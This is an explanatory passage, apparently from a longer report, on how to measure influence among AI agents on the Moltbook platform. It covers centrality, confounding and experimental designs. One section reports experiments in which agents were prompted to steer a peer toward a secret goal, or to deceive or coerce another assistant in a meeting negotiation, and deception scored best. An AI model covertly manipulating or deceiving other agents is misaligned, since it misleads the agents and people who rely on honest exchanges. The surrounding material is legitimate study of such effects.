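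Betweenness on Moltbook depended largely on how much an account commented. It correlated at 0.875 with the number of accounts an agent responded to and at 0.410 with the number that responded to the agent. An operator could therefore raise an agent's betweenness by having it comment on everything, as long as some others answered. A high score may reflect the operator's token budget more than other agents' need for an intermediary.

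On Moltbook, the most connected accounts also tended to have links with poorly connected ones. Li and colleagues measured this with degree assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links held by the accounts at either end of each link, and found a value of −0.185. The value would be −1 in a star network, where every link joins a central account to one with no other links.

Negative assortativity could be a side effect of a few very large hubs. An account with thousands of links has to link mainly to small accounts, because there aren't thousands of large ones. *Structural Divergence* tested this by comparing the real network with its shuffled networks, in which each account keeps its number of links. Assortativity was more negative in the real network, so hub size does not fully explain it.

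Both studies also found high clustering, meaning that accounts with a contact in common were often linked to each other. Unlike the outer members of a star, many accounts around a hub could therefore have continued a conversation without it.

### Removing the hubs

One way to study dependence on hubs is to delete them from the data and see what remains connected. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, did this with a Moltbook network of almost 40,000 accounts. They ignored the direction of links and measured the giant component, the largest set of accounts in which one can get from any member to any other by following links. At first it contained 99.9% of the accounts. The table gives the share of it that was left after deleting between 1% and 20% of the accounts:

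| Which accounts were deleted | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 99% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
| Those that received comments from the most others | 98% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
| Those that commented on the most others' posts | 75% | 59% | 45% | 15% |

Deleting 20% of accounts at random left 78% of the original accounts connected, out of a possible 80%. Deleting the roughly 400 accounts that received comments from the most others also had almost no effect, but deleting the roughly 400 that commented on the most others' posts cut off about a quarter of the network.

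Sodano and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's structure may depend more on the agents that start interactions than on those that attract attention. This is right as a description of the graph, but it is less clear whether other agents would have missed the busy commenters. The median account in the data wrote one comment, while a single account wrote 120,969, almost 8% of the total. If a newcomer publishes one post and its only comment comes from a script that pastes "great point!" everywhere, deleting the script isolates the newcomer in the graph, but the newcomer loses nothing of value.

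The simulation also holds everyone else's behavior fixed. If the site had suspended those 400 accounts, other agents would have seen different posts at the top of their feeds and different comments under them. Some would have formed new links, and the network might have recovered within a day. Others might have lost their only source of useful replies and stopped visiting. To find out, the site's owner would have to hide a randomly chosen set of busy commenters for a few days, then compare the accounts those commenters usually answered to similar accounts whose usual commenters stayed visible.

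### How some agents become central

A network can develop hubs even if its members start out equal. In preferential attachment, an agent that already has many links is more likely to gain new ones. If one agent has 90 links, another has 10, and newcomers choose between them in proportion to their links, the first will gain, on average, nine new links for every one the second gains. A small early lead, perhaps due to luck, can therefore grow into a large one.

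Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied how this might happen among language-model agents. The agents worked on shared questions or debated them. Each simulation began with four unconnected agents, two of each of two types, and ran for 100 steps. The types differed in model, assigned role or both. At each step, either a new agent joined and formed links with existing ones, or existing agents formed links with each other. An agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the receiver decided how much text, further discussion and reasoning effort to allot to the connection.

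Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured each type's influence as its total outgoing communication divided by its total incoming communication. The stronger model generally had the higher ratio. GPT-4.1 scored higher than its "mini" version, and a large Llama model scored higher than a small one.

Roles could reverse the advantage of a stronger model. When every agent ran on the same Gemini model, "explainers" became more central than "verifiers", and "proponents" in a debate became more central than "opponents". These differences persisted when the explainers and proponents ran on a weaker model than their counterparts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior jobs.

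The analogy to a glass ceiling is imperfect because an explainer's job is to send information and a verifier's is to examine it. A high ratio of outgoing to incoming communication might only mean that both agents are following their instructions. There would be a glass ceiling in the usual sense if the other agents ignored a verifier that had found a real mistake.

Centrality affected the quality of the answers. The researchers held the networks that had formed fixed and ran them for five more rounds of communication on 50 questions. Correct answers spread when the prominent agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they were not. Weakening the links from explainers to verifiers modestly improved accuracy in the networks with unreliable explainers but reduced it in those where the prominent agents were reliable.

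Part of the inequality came from the experiment's own rules. The program that ran the simulation chose which type would receive the next message with probability

$$P(R) = \frac{D_R + N_R\,\delta}{D + N\delta}$$

where $D_R$ is the communication that agents of type R have already received, $N_R$ is their number, $D$ and $N$ are the totals for both types, and $\delta$ is a baseline that gives everyone some chance. Suppose there are ten agents of each type, $\delta$ is 1, and R has received 30 units and the other type 10. R's chance is then $(30 + 10)/(40 + 20)$, or two thirds, before any agent has made a decision. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that both this rule and the agents' choices shaped the result. They defend it as realistic, since agents with limited budgets can't see everyone. The agents' choices still helped determine which type got ahead.

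The experiment also cannot show whether one agent, such as a particular explainer, could become more powerful than every other agent of its type. After choosing a type, the program chose an agent of that type at random, so an agent's past success gave it no advantage over the others. The results do show how a model or a role can become prominent.

### Rankings that may create the leaders they measure

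Moltbook's own rules favor accounts that already have a lead, because the site displays karma and can rank posts by votes. Similar features made it hard to interpret another set of experiments, in which leaders emerged among agents that began as equals.

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, had 9 to 25 language-model agents draw on a shared canvas for about an hour. Each controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole picture, and nobody told them what to draw. Without further rules, they produced a collage of unrelated images. Auber then required any agent that could not describe the canvas within a word limit to copy a neighbor. The drawings became simpler and more alike, and the agents copied some neighbors more than others.

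In the last phase, a separate agent scored how well each drawing agent predicted the effect of its own actions on the canvas. All the agents could see the ranking and choose to follow the best predictors. Some became leaders that others imitated, until a new pattern appeared elsewhere on the canvas and the ranking changed. Auber calls this a "proto-hierarchy" and suggests that such inequality may be unavoidable when agents predict and imitate one another.

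Agents may have followed the leaders because the experiment published a list of leaders and provided a way to follow them. Auber concedes that these features may have amplified the hierarchy and says that the experiments cannot yet settle the question. But he notes that agents were already imitating some agents more than others in the earlier phase, before there was any ranking, and that the difference persisted.

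That earlier inequality is weak evidence of leadership. If each of nine agents copied one of the other eight at random, about three would have no imitators. Chance would not explain why the same agents kept attracting imitators, but their positions on the canvas might. Auber did not control for position or for the order in which agents appeared in the prompt. The agents also ran on the same model, so two could draw similar things without either copying the other. Auber proposes repeating the experiment without visible scores, which would show how much of the hierarchy remains.

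On Moltbook, the equivalent would be to hide karma and show posts in random order to a randomly chosen group of agents. If the same accounts still drew the most replies from that group, something about their posts or names would be attracting the replies. If the replies were spread across more accounts, the original accounts would owe much of their position to the site's ranking.

### Opportunity without effect

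An agent's position in the network gives it only an opportunity to influence others, even if the position did not result from a ranking. Bonacich warns that his measure can be very misleading unless the members of a network are equal in other relevant ways, because it ignores the value of what they offer, their rights and duties, and their ties to outsiders. For example, an agent with only one contact may hold the signing key that everyone needs, and an agent at the center of a work group may lack permission to change anything.

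An agent's centrality in the interaction network shows how well placed it is to spread an idea, but not whether it changed what other agents did or whether the idea would have spread without it. For example, the idea of *isnād* became well known after eudaemon_0 took it up from AI-Noon. With responses from 1,244 accounts, eudaemon_0 was in an excellent position to spread it. But its centrality would be the same if those accounts had only thanked it and gone on as before, or if the idea had spread on its merits and would have reached most of them through someone else.

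Researchers who build their own groups can separate an agent's effect from that of its position by moving the same agent from the edge of the network to the center and comparing the group's decisions. On Moltbook, they have to look for changes in what other agents did after encountering eudaemon_0's posts, and compare those agents with similar ones that never saw the posts.

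## Influence as a change in what other agents do

Suppose eudaemon_0 posts a warning that a plug-in steals passwords, and another agent, B, deletes the plug-in that evening. B might have deleted it anyway if it had read the same warning elsewhere or its operator had seen the news.

A researcher who controls B can test the warning's effect by running B many times from the same saved files, with and without the warning in its input. If B deletes the plug-in in 80 of 100 runs with the warning and 20 of 100 without it, Dahl's $M$ is 0.6.

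### A formula for influence

Dahl's formula covers a single response, but B may have many possible actions, and eudaemon_0 could have posted many different things. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that includes them all. They trained agents to play simple games and gave an agent extra reward when its actions changed what the others did.

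The measure compares B's probabilities after A's actual action, $a$, with B's average probabilities over everything A might have done:

$$c = \sum_b p(b \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}, \qquad p(b) = \sum_{a'} p(b \mid a')\,p(a')$$

Here $b$ runs over B's possible actions and $a'$ over A's, and all the probabilities are for B's situation. If there are several other agents, A's total influence is the sum of its scores for each.

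Say A posts the warning half the time and otherwise stays silent. B deletes the plug-in with probability 0.8 after a warning and 0.2 after silence, so its average probability is 0.5. When A posts the warning,

$$c = 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

If B ignored A, the two sets of probabilities would be the same and $c$ would be zero.

The score also depends on how often A posts warnings. If A posts one 90% of the time, B's average probability of deleting the plug-in is 0.74, and a warning scores only 0.014 bits, even though B reacts exactly as before and $M$ is still 0.6. An agent that always posted a warning would score zero, because the average would include no other action. The formula therefore measures how much A's choice on one occasion mattered, and it can badly understate what would change if A were absent.

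The formula also doesn't show whether the influence was good for anyone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that Jaques and colleagues' reward counts an effect whether or not it benefits the influencer or its targets. In one of their games, the influence did help. The influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movements that there was an apple out of view.

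Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should generally be useful to the receiver. Their receivers learned only from rewards in the game, so they had no reason to act on an uninformative message. This argument is weaker for language model assistants, because developers have trained them to be helpful and they may never find out whether following a message was a mistake.

The score's average over many rounds equals the mutual information between A's actions and B's, which is how much you learn about one from knowing the other. Jaques and colleagues could calculate how B would have responded to actions A never took. A researcher with only a log of posts can also calculate mutual information, but it may be high for two agents that have never encountered each other.

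### Why a log can show influence that isn't there

Two instances of the same model may behave alike without any contact. Agents may also behave alike because they react to the same feed and heartbeat file. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, where connected people also tend to share surroundings that affect them. For example, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that Moltbook posts that had already received attention tended to get upvoted. The voters may have been copying one another, or the site may have shown them the same posts.

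Agents also choose whom to answer. Suppose security-minded agents back up their files 50% of the time and others 10%, whatever they read. An account posts advice about backups. Of 100 agents that reply, 80 are security-minded, but of 100 that don't, only 20 are:

| | Security-minded agents that back up | Other agents that back up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that replied | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 |
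| 100 that did not reply | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 |

Agents that replied are 24 percentage points more likely to make a backup, although the advice had no effect on anyone.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem using two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump, they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey from jumping would make Ian less likely to jump only in the first case.

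They show that researchers generally cannot separate influence from hidden similarity using only data on who knows whom and who did what. Joey's past behavior is evidence of his taste for thrills and, since friends tend to be alike, of Ian's too. It therefore helps predict what Ian will do next, even if Joey doesn't influence him. Adjusting for Ian's own past behavior doesn't remove the problem. To remove it, the researcher would have to observe the traits that explain either Ian's behavior or the friendship. On Moltbook, the hidden traits include each agent's model, its SOUL.md and its operator's instructions.

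Comparing the two directions of a one-way link can suggest influence where there is none. Most links on Moltbook go one way, so when B answers A but A never answers B, one could check whether A's past predicts B's behavior better than B's past predicts A's. Shalizi and Thomas tested this comparison on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people, none of whom influenced anyone. The prediction from A to B was stronger in about 77% of the networks, when an unbiased test would have given about 50%.

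One proposed test repeatedly splits the members of a network into two random halves and checks whether one half's past behavior helps predict the other half's later behavior. Because the split ignores the links between members, it avoids selecting pairs that are alike, but the test may be too weak to detect real influence. On Moltbook, it could also give a false positive when the heartbeat file changes, because some agents would fetch the new file and change their behavior before others.

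### Looking for influence in Moltbook's posts

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* is the most direct attempt to test from the public record whether Moltbook's agents change one another. It covers 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts and about 1.8 million comments, from Moltbook's launch to 8 February 2026. A language model turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places posts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then checked whether the content of each account's posts changed over time.

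A study of Moltbook first compared the earlier and later halves of each account's posts, using accounts with at least ten posts. Most accounts' posts had shifted only modestly, and those of the most active accounts had shifted least. The posts did not shift in a common direction or toward the average Moltbook post.

The researchers next tested whether agents wrote more of what others had upvoted. They took ten consecutive posts by an account, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and examined the account's next ten posts. If those are 0.05 closer to the high-scoring posts than the original ten were, and 0.02 farther from the low-scoring posts, the account's "net progress" is 0.07. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores among the original ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centered on zero and almost entirely overlapped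 with the shuffled ones.

This test may have had little feedback to use. *Form Without Function* found that 53.9% of posts over a 40-day period received no upvotes. Shuffling scores changes little when most of them are zero. If only two of an account's ten posts had any upvotes, one of its three "high-scoring" posts would have been chosen arbitrarily from the eight with none.

The researchers then tested whether commenting on a post made an agent's own posts more like it. They compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before its comment with the 20 it wrote afterward. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison using random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If an agent's posts moved equally closer to both, the change probably came from the day's topics. The changes in similarity again centered on zero and looked much like the baseline, a result the researchers call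 "interaction without influence".

It also calculated PageRank separately for each day to look for lasting leaders. The share held by the top ten accounts dropped sharply after the first few days, and the leading accounts kept changing. Part of the drop is expected, because the daily network grew from 19 accounts on 28 January to 23,262 on 4 February. Less than two weeks is also a short time to judge whether leadership lasts.

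Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 (33%) received comments, compared with 81% of posts in the study's data, so few agents may have seen the questions. Only one post received valid recommendations, which did not agree with one another. With so few responses, this is weak evidence that the community had no recognized leaders.

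### What these tests could miss

The results are good evidence that agents have no strong, general tendency to write like the accounts they reply to, but much weaker evidence that no agent influenced another.

Brief effects would be hard to detect. If an agent's first post after commenting were 0.4 more similar to the post it had commented on, and its next 19 posts were unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.02. An account also needs 40 posts to fill both windows, but the average author in the data wrote about seven and a half. The test therefore applies mainly to very active accounts, which also changed least.

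The random posts are an imperfect baseline because agents may have read some of them. If reading a post influences an agent whether or not it comments, the random posts and the posts that agents answered could look alike even though both had an effect. An average over all the answered posts also cannot show whether one unusual account, such as eudaemon_0, had an effect that most accounts lacked.

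The tests would also miss what agents did away from the site, such as deleting a plug-in after reading a warning. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that Moltbook's agents also work as personal assistants and coding agents elsewhere.

*MoltNet* (2026) covered a longer period, measured different outcomes, and came to a less negative conclusion. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their posts then drifted away from their stated personas. It also found more conflict in replies when a thread's early posts were hostile.

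Both studies could be right, because upvotes might affect how much agents write without shifting them toward the topics that got the upvotes. But *MoltNet*'s findings are open to Shalizi and Thomas's objection. An account may get many upvotes during a busy period when it would have posted more anyway, and a divisive topic can provoke both the hostile opening and the hostile replies.

### Experiments on influence between agents

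In an experiment, the researcher decides which agents try to influence others, so differences between the groups are much easier to interpret. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, ran pairs of language-model agents. The first agent just did its job in the baseline runs and was also instructed to influence the second agent in the treatment runs.

They distinguish the effect of attempting influence from the effect of being prompted to attempt it, because some agents refuse. Suppose the second agent agrees to a request in 10% of baseline runs. In 100 runs where the first agent is prompted to influence the second, 50 agents make a real attempt and succeed 20 times, while the other 50 refuse but still get their way 5 times. The prompt raises the success rate by 15 points, from 10% to 25%. Among agents that make an attempt, the rate is 40%, which is 30 points above the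 baseline.

The 15-point figure is a fair estimate of the prompt's effect, because the researcher chose which runs received it. The 30-point figure is less reliable, since agents may be more willing to try when the target looks easy to persuade.

The setting closest to Moltbook was a research forum. Two agents worked on a machine-learning problem, each with its own approach, and could communicate only by posting findings and sharing files. In the treatment runs, the first agent had a secret goal of drawing the second to a different approach, without making up results. A language model then rated from 0 to 1 how far the second agent had moved, and 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction.

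The secret goal made a change of direction 21.36 percentage points more likely, an $M$ of about 0.21 in Dahl's terms. The effect depended strongly on which models were paired. It exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself. It was clearly positive in 12 of the 23 pairings, and too small or uncertain to count as an effect in the other 11.

Repetition may have increased influence. In one pairing, the second agent changed direction in 20% of the 15 pilot runs, which lasted 8 sessions each, and in 64% of the 207 runs that lasted 16 sessions. The pilot was small, but if influence builds up over many posts, an experiment that shows each agent a single post will underestimate it.

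In the other peer setting, two assistants arranged a meeting for their employers. Each employer's favorite time was inconvenient for the other, but one time suited both reasonably well. The first assistant scored 1 for getting its employer's favorite time, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no meeting:

| First assistant's instructions | Favorite time | Acceptable time | No meeting | Average score |
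|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Persuasion got the favorite time more than 13 times as often as fair negotiation did, but so many negotiations failed that it had no effect on the average score. Some of its success may have come from stubbornness rather than argument, because the persuading assistant was also told to hold out for the favorite time. The result for coercion is probably too low, because a set-up mistake ended those runs after 8 messages instead of 12.

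How often the second assistant gave in to persuasion depended heavily on its model. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the other side's favorite time in 62% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1%. An agent that looks influential among one set of models may therefore have almost no influence among another.

Smith and colleagues also tested agents that had to approve or reject another agent's request. On average, these agents approved requests more often when the requester was instructed to exert influence.

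These experiments show that one agent can change what another does, even when it can communicate only through posts on a shared forum. They don't show how often agents try to do so without being told to, and they involve only two agents at a time.

### When one more peer makes the difference

In a larger group, an agent's effect may depend on how many others already agree with it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions on subjects such as green energy. In each prompt, they gave the model its own earlier answer and the percentage of its ten peers who had answered the opposite way, then asked for a final answer.

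The models rarely changed their answers at low levels of disagreement, changed them much more often around a threshold, and nearly always changed them at high levels. The threshold was generally above 70% disagreement for Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 40 to 50% for GPT-4o-mini.

The threshold also depended on the starting answer. When asked whether it felt positively about green energy, Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" half the time at 63% disagreement, but switched from "no" to "yes" half the time only at 93%. For questions about what it valued, "yes" was harder to change, with a threshold of 85% compared with 63% for "no".

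One agent's influence is hard to describe with a single number when other agents tend to change their answers only once enough of their peers disagree. Suppose a model changes its answer 5% of the time when six of its ten peers disagree, 50% when seven do, and 90% when eight do. The seventh peer to disagree raises the rate by 45 percentage points, while the second may not raise it at all. The same behavior by an agent could therefore seem to have no influence in one test and a large influence in another, depending on how many other peers disagree.

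In this part of the experiment, the models saw only percentages in a prompt, not actual peers, so they never had to weigh an argument or decide whether to trust a particular agent. They might even respond to the number itself. Telling them that the percentages came from a random draw would test this. Both models are also old by current standards, and their thresholds differ, so newer models may not behave the same way.

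### Effects that outlast the agent

Researchers can also test influence by removing an agent, but the result depends on when they remove it. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a discussion of abortion among 200 language-model agents with profiles based on Reddit users. Most of the agents were in favor. The researchers added 80 agents that always argued against, and withdrew them after 10, 20 or 30 of the 50 rounds.

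When the 80 agents left after round 10, opposition at the end was only 1 percentage point higher than it would have been without them. When they left after round 30, it was 5.5 points higher, although they had been gone for 20 rounds. He et al. describe the second result as equivalent to keeping the agents until the end. But elsewhere they report that keeping them raised opposition by 12.5 points, so it is unclear how much of the effect persisted.

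If some of an agent's influence persisted after its removal, removing the agent late could make it look unimportant, because the others would already have changed their minds and would keep persuading one another. To measure the agent's whole effect, a researcher has to compare runs with the agent to runs in which it was never present.

The same paper tested a single opposing agent in a group of 50 others. When no one could see its posts, 10.4% of the group ended up opposed. This rose to 23.4% when half the group could see them and to 42.9% when everyone could. But in the group of 200, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. The simulations differed in size and set-up, but visibility may matter more than the number of agents. If so, whoever decides which posts agents see on a real platform would hold much of the single agent's influence.

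He and colleagues present these simulations as illustrations of what is possible. The "human-like" participants were language models, so the results may apply better to communities of agents than to people. However, the researchers gave each participant a profile with opinions from the start, while agents on Moltbook have different instructions and read different material.

### A minimal experiment for a live community

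Moltbook's owner could test whether eudaemon_0 can influence other agents by randomly choosing which of them see one of its posts. The post might recommend subscribing to a particular submolt, which is harmless, and the site could count subscriptions among agents that saw the post and those that didn't. The researchers would choose one outcome in advance, such as the share of agents that subscribe within 48 hours, so that they couldn't try many outcomes and report whichever one happened to change.

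Three groups would be enough. With invented results:

| What the agents in each group see | Subscribe within 48 hours |
|---|---|
| eudaemon_0's recommendation | 12% |
| The same text from an unknown account | 10% |
| A post by eudaemon_0 on another subject | 9% |

eudaemon_0's recommendation raised subscriptions by 3 points over its unrelated post. Of these, 2 points depended on its name, since the same text from an unknown account achieved only 1.

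Random assignment deals with the problems that make the comment log misleading. Agents that run on the same model would be spread across all three groups, each group would see the same feed apart from this post, and no agent would choose its own group. The researchers would have to count every agent in each group, including those that ignored the post, because counting only agents that replied would bring back the problem in the backup example.

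The experiment would need about 1,600 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 3,800 in each to detect the 2-point difference. Three groups of that size would include most of the accounts that now post or comment on Moltbook in a week. Accounts with the same operator would also have to go in the same group, which would raise the number needed.

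Agents might also pass on what they had read. If an agent in the first group repeated the recommendation where the others could see it, subscriptions would rise in all three groups and the measured effect would shrink. The researchers could reduce this problem by putting agents that often talk to one another in the same group, though that would again require more agents.

To test for lasting power, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment a month or two later with a different request.

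Outsiders who can't control the feed can still randomize their own messages. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, did something similar on Reddit, where accounts that appeared to be humans or bots gave users symbolic awards. Some awards praised the recipient's logic, sensitivity or integrity. As a control, others came without praise and explained that the recipient had won a random draw. Oda and colleagues concluded that users may be resilient to such simple manipulation, although the awards encouraged them to communicate directly.

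On Moltbook, a researcher's agent could likewise reply to randomly chosen accounts, recommending something to some and leaving a neutral comment for others. This would measure that agent's influence, but not eudaemon_0's.

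## An agent's weight in a group's decision

A group of agents that must settle on one answer is easier to study than a forum, because a researcher can ask how much each agent contributed to that answer. When the group votes formally, the voting rules determine part of each agent's weight.

### Weight in a vote

Suppose three agents vote on whether to release a piece of software. The planner has 50 votes, the coder has 49 and the tester has 1, and a release needs 51. The planner can approve a release with the support of either of the others, but the coder and the tester can't approve one without the planner, because they have only 50 votes between them. So the coder has less power than the planner and no more than the tester, even though it has almost as many votes as the planner.

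The Banzhaf index, which bears the name of the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a voter is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every combination of yes votes that would pass the proposal, then finds the voters who could defeat it by switching to no:

| Who votes yes | Total votes | Who could defeat the proposal by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | 99 | Planner, coder |
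| Planner and tester | 51 | Planner, tester |
| All three | 100 | Planner |

Three of the five entries in the last column are the planner's, so its index is 3/5. The coder and the tester have one entry each, so each has an index of 1/5 and they have equal power, even though the coder has 48 more votes.

The index is closely related to Dahl's $M$. If every agent votes at random, a release passes 75% of the time when the planner votes yes and never when it votes no, so the planner's $M$ is 0.75. A release passes 50% of the time when the coder votes yes and 25% when it votes no, so the coder's $M$ is 0.25, and so is the tester's. Dividing each $M$ by the sum of all three, 1.25, gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 again.

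Averaging over every possible vote also gives a sensible answer for the three code reviewers, who each had an $M$ of zero when all three rejected the same code. Each reviewer has a Banzhaf index of 1/3, because each would be decisive if the other two disagreed. The index describes what the rules allow an agent to do, regardless of how it voted on a particular occasion.

The calculation assumes that the agents vote independently, which is doubtful if some of them run on the same model. Suppose the coder and the tester share a model and always vote alike. They then act as one voter with 50 votes. A release needs both that voter and the planner, so the planner's $M$ falls from 0.75 to 0.5 even though the voting rules are the same.

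The Banzhaf index also doesn't measure persuasion. Three agents with one vote each have equal power under the rules, but if one of them regularly changes the others' minds before the vote, that agent largely decides the result. Measuring this influence requires a model of how the agents' opinions change.

### Weight in a discussion

Researchers in opinion dynamics, the field that Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) survey in a review of the same name, have built many such models. One that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 has turned out to describe discussions among language-model agents fairly well. In the version that Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, apply to AI agents, agent $i$'s belief in the next round is

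$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

The three terms pull the agent in different directions:

- $\gamma_i s_i$ pulls it back to its starting belief, $s_i$. The number $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, is its stubbornness.
- $(1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t)$ keeps it near the belief it held a moment ago. The number $\alpha_i$ sets how much of that belief it retains.
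- $(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij} b_j(t)$ pulls it toward its peers. The number $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that goes to agent $j$, and an agent's shares add up to 1.

A belief can be one probability, such as the chance that a plug-in is malicious, or a list of probabilities for the possible answers to a question.

Take three agents, A, B and C, that all read one another and give both peers equal attention. None retains its previous belief, so $\alpha = 0$ for all of them. A's stubbornness is 0.8, while B's and C's is 0.2. The rules become

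$$b_A = 0.8s_A + 0.1(b_B + b_C)$$
$$b_B = 0.2s_B + 0.4(b_A + b_C)$$
$$b_C = 0.2s_C + 0.4(b_A + b_B)$$

where the beliefs on the right are those of the previous round. If A starts out certain that the plug-in is malicious and B and C start out certain that it is safe, the discussion goes like this:

| Round | A's belief that it is malicious | B's and C's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
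| 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Eventually | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The last row follows from the rules. Once the beliefs stop changing, B and C hold the same belief, $y$, and A holds $x$. Then $y = 0.4x + 0.4y$, which gives $y = \tfrac{2}{3}x$, and $x = 0.8 + 0.2y$, which gives $x = \tfrac{12}{13}$ and $y = \tfrac{8}{13}$. The group's average belief is $\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{12}{13} + \tfrac{8}{13} + \tfrac{8}{13}\right) \approx 0.72$. Since only A started with a belief above zero, 0.72 is A's influence weight, the share of the group's final belief that comes from A's starting belief. B and C each have a weight of 0.14.

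The same steps work for any group. Let $H$ be a table of the weights that agents put on one another's last beliefs and on their own, and let $\Gamma$ be a table with each agent's stubbornness on the diagonal. Beliefs stop changing when $b^* = \Gamma s + Hb^*$, so

$$b^* = (I-H)^{-1}\Gamma s$$

provided that enough agents have some stubbornness for the process to settle. Averaging each column of $(I-H)^{-1}\Gamma$ gives the agents' influence weights, which add up to 1.

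A has five times the weight of B or C, although all three occupy the same position in the network, so every centrality measure would rank them equally. They also have equal Banzhaf indices if each has one vote. In this group, whoever sets the length of the discussion before the vote decides the result. A would lose two to one with no discussion and would still lose after two rounds, because B and C are at 0.48, but it would win unanimously after three.

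A's weight depends on the others' stubbornness as much as on its own. If B and C also had a stubbornness of 0.8, each agent would have a weight of 1/3. If B and C had no stubbornness, A would have all the weight even if its own stubbornness were only 0.01, though the group would need hundreds of rounds to converge.

### What gives an agent weight

Bause and colleagues looked for the source of these weights in real discussions. They had groups of five agents, all running on the same model, discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and from tests of social bias and common sense. Each agent gave its reasoning, its answer and a probability for every option. In some groups, prompts assigned the agents communication styles or roles, such as a mathematician or a careless student.

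For each question, the researchers searched for the values of stubbornness, memory and attention that best reproduced the agents' stated probabilities, then calculated the influence weights from those values. The fit was close, with a typical error of 4 or 5 percentage points. But a close fit is easier to get with many adjustable values, and five agents have 25 between them on every question. On the social-bias test, whose questions have three options, five rounds give only about 50 independent numbers to fit.

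A few agents usually held most of the weight, but which agents they were changed from question to question. The best predictor was confidence, which Bause and colleagues define as

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the agent's starting probabilities}}{\log d}$$

where $d$ is the number of options. An agent that gives four options 25% each has a confidence of 0. One that gives them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has a confidence of 0.32, and one that gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has 0.88. Confidence relative to the other agents mattered more than its absolute level. An agent at 0.32 might therefore lead a group of waverers and follow in a group of zealots.

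Competence also correlated with influence, though less strongly than stubbornness did. The researchers measured competence as the probability an agent initially gave to the correct answer. An agent's assigned role affected its influence too. Since the role changes how the agent sounds to its peers, this suggests that they respond partly to how confident it appears.

A statistical model that used all these features predicted with about 90% accuracy whether a given agent would be the most influential of the five. Always guessing "no" would be right about 80% of the time, so the improvement is real but modest. A related model explained about 70% of the variation in how much influence agents had, which is better evidence that the fitted weights are more than noise.

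The link between stubbornness and influence needs more caution. Bause and colleagues report that the stubborn agents in a group become the most influential, but their formula for the weights multiplies each agent's column by its stubbornness. An agent with zero stubbornness therefore gets zero weight, however closely the others listen to it. An agent whose argument persuades everyone in the first round could get very little weight if it would have dropped the argument had someone found a mistake. The finding about confidence is better supported, because confident agents also scored higher on a separate measure of how much attention each agent receives from its peers, which leaves stubbornness out.

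The weights also describe where a discussion would end if it went on indefinitely, but the agents had only five rounds. This matters most when every agent has very little stubbornness, because the group then settles slowly and small errors in the fit can change the weights a lot. The agents nearly always reached consensus, which in this model generally requires little stubbornness. The researchers excluded the 4% of fitted cases in which the calculation was too unstable from their analysis of influence.

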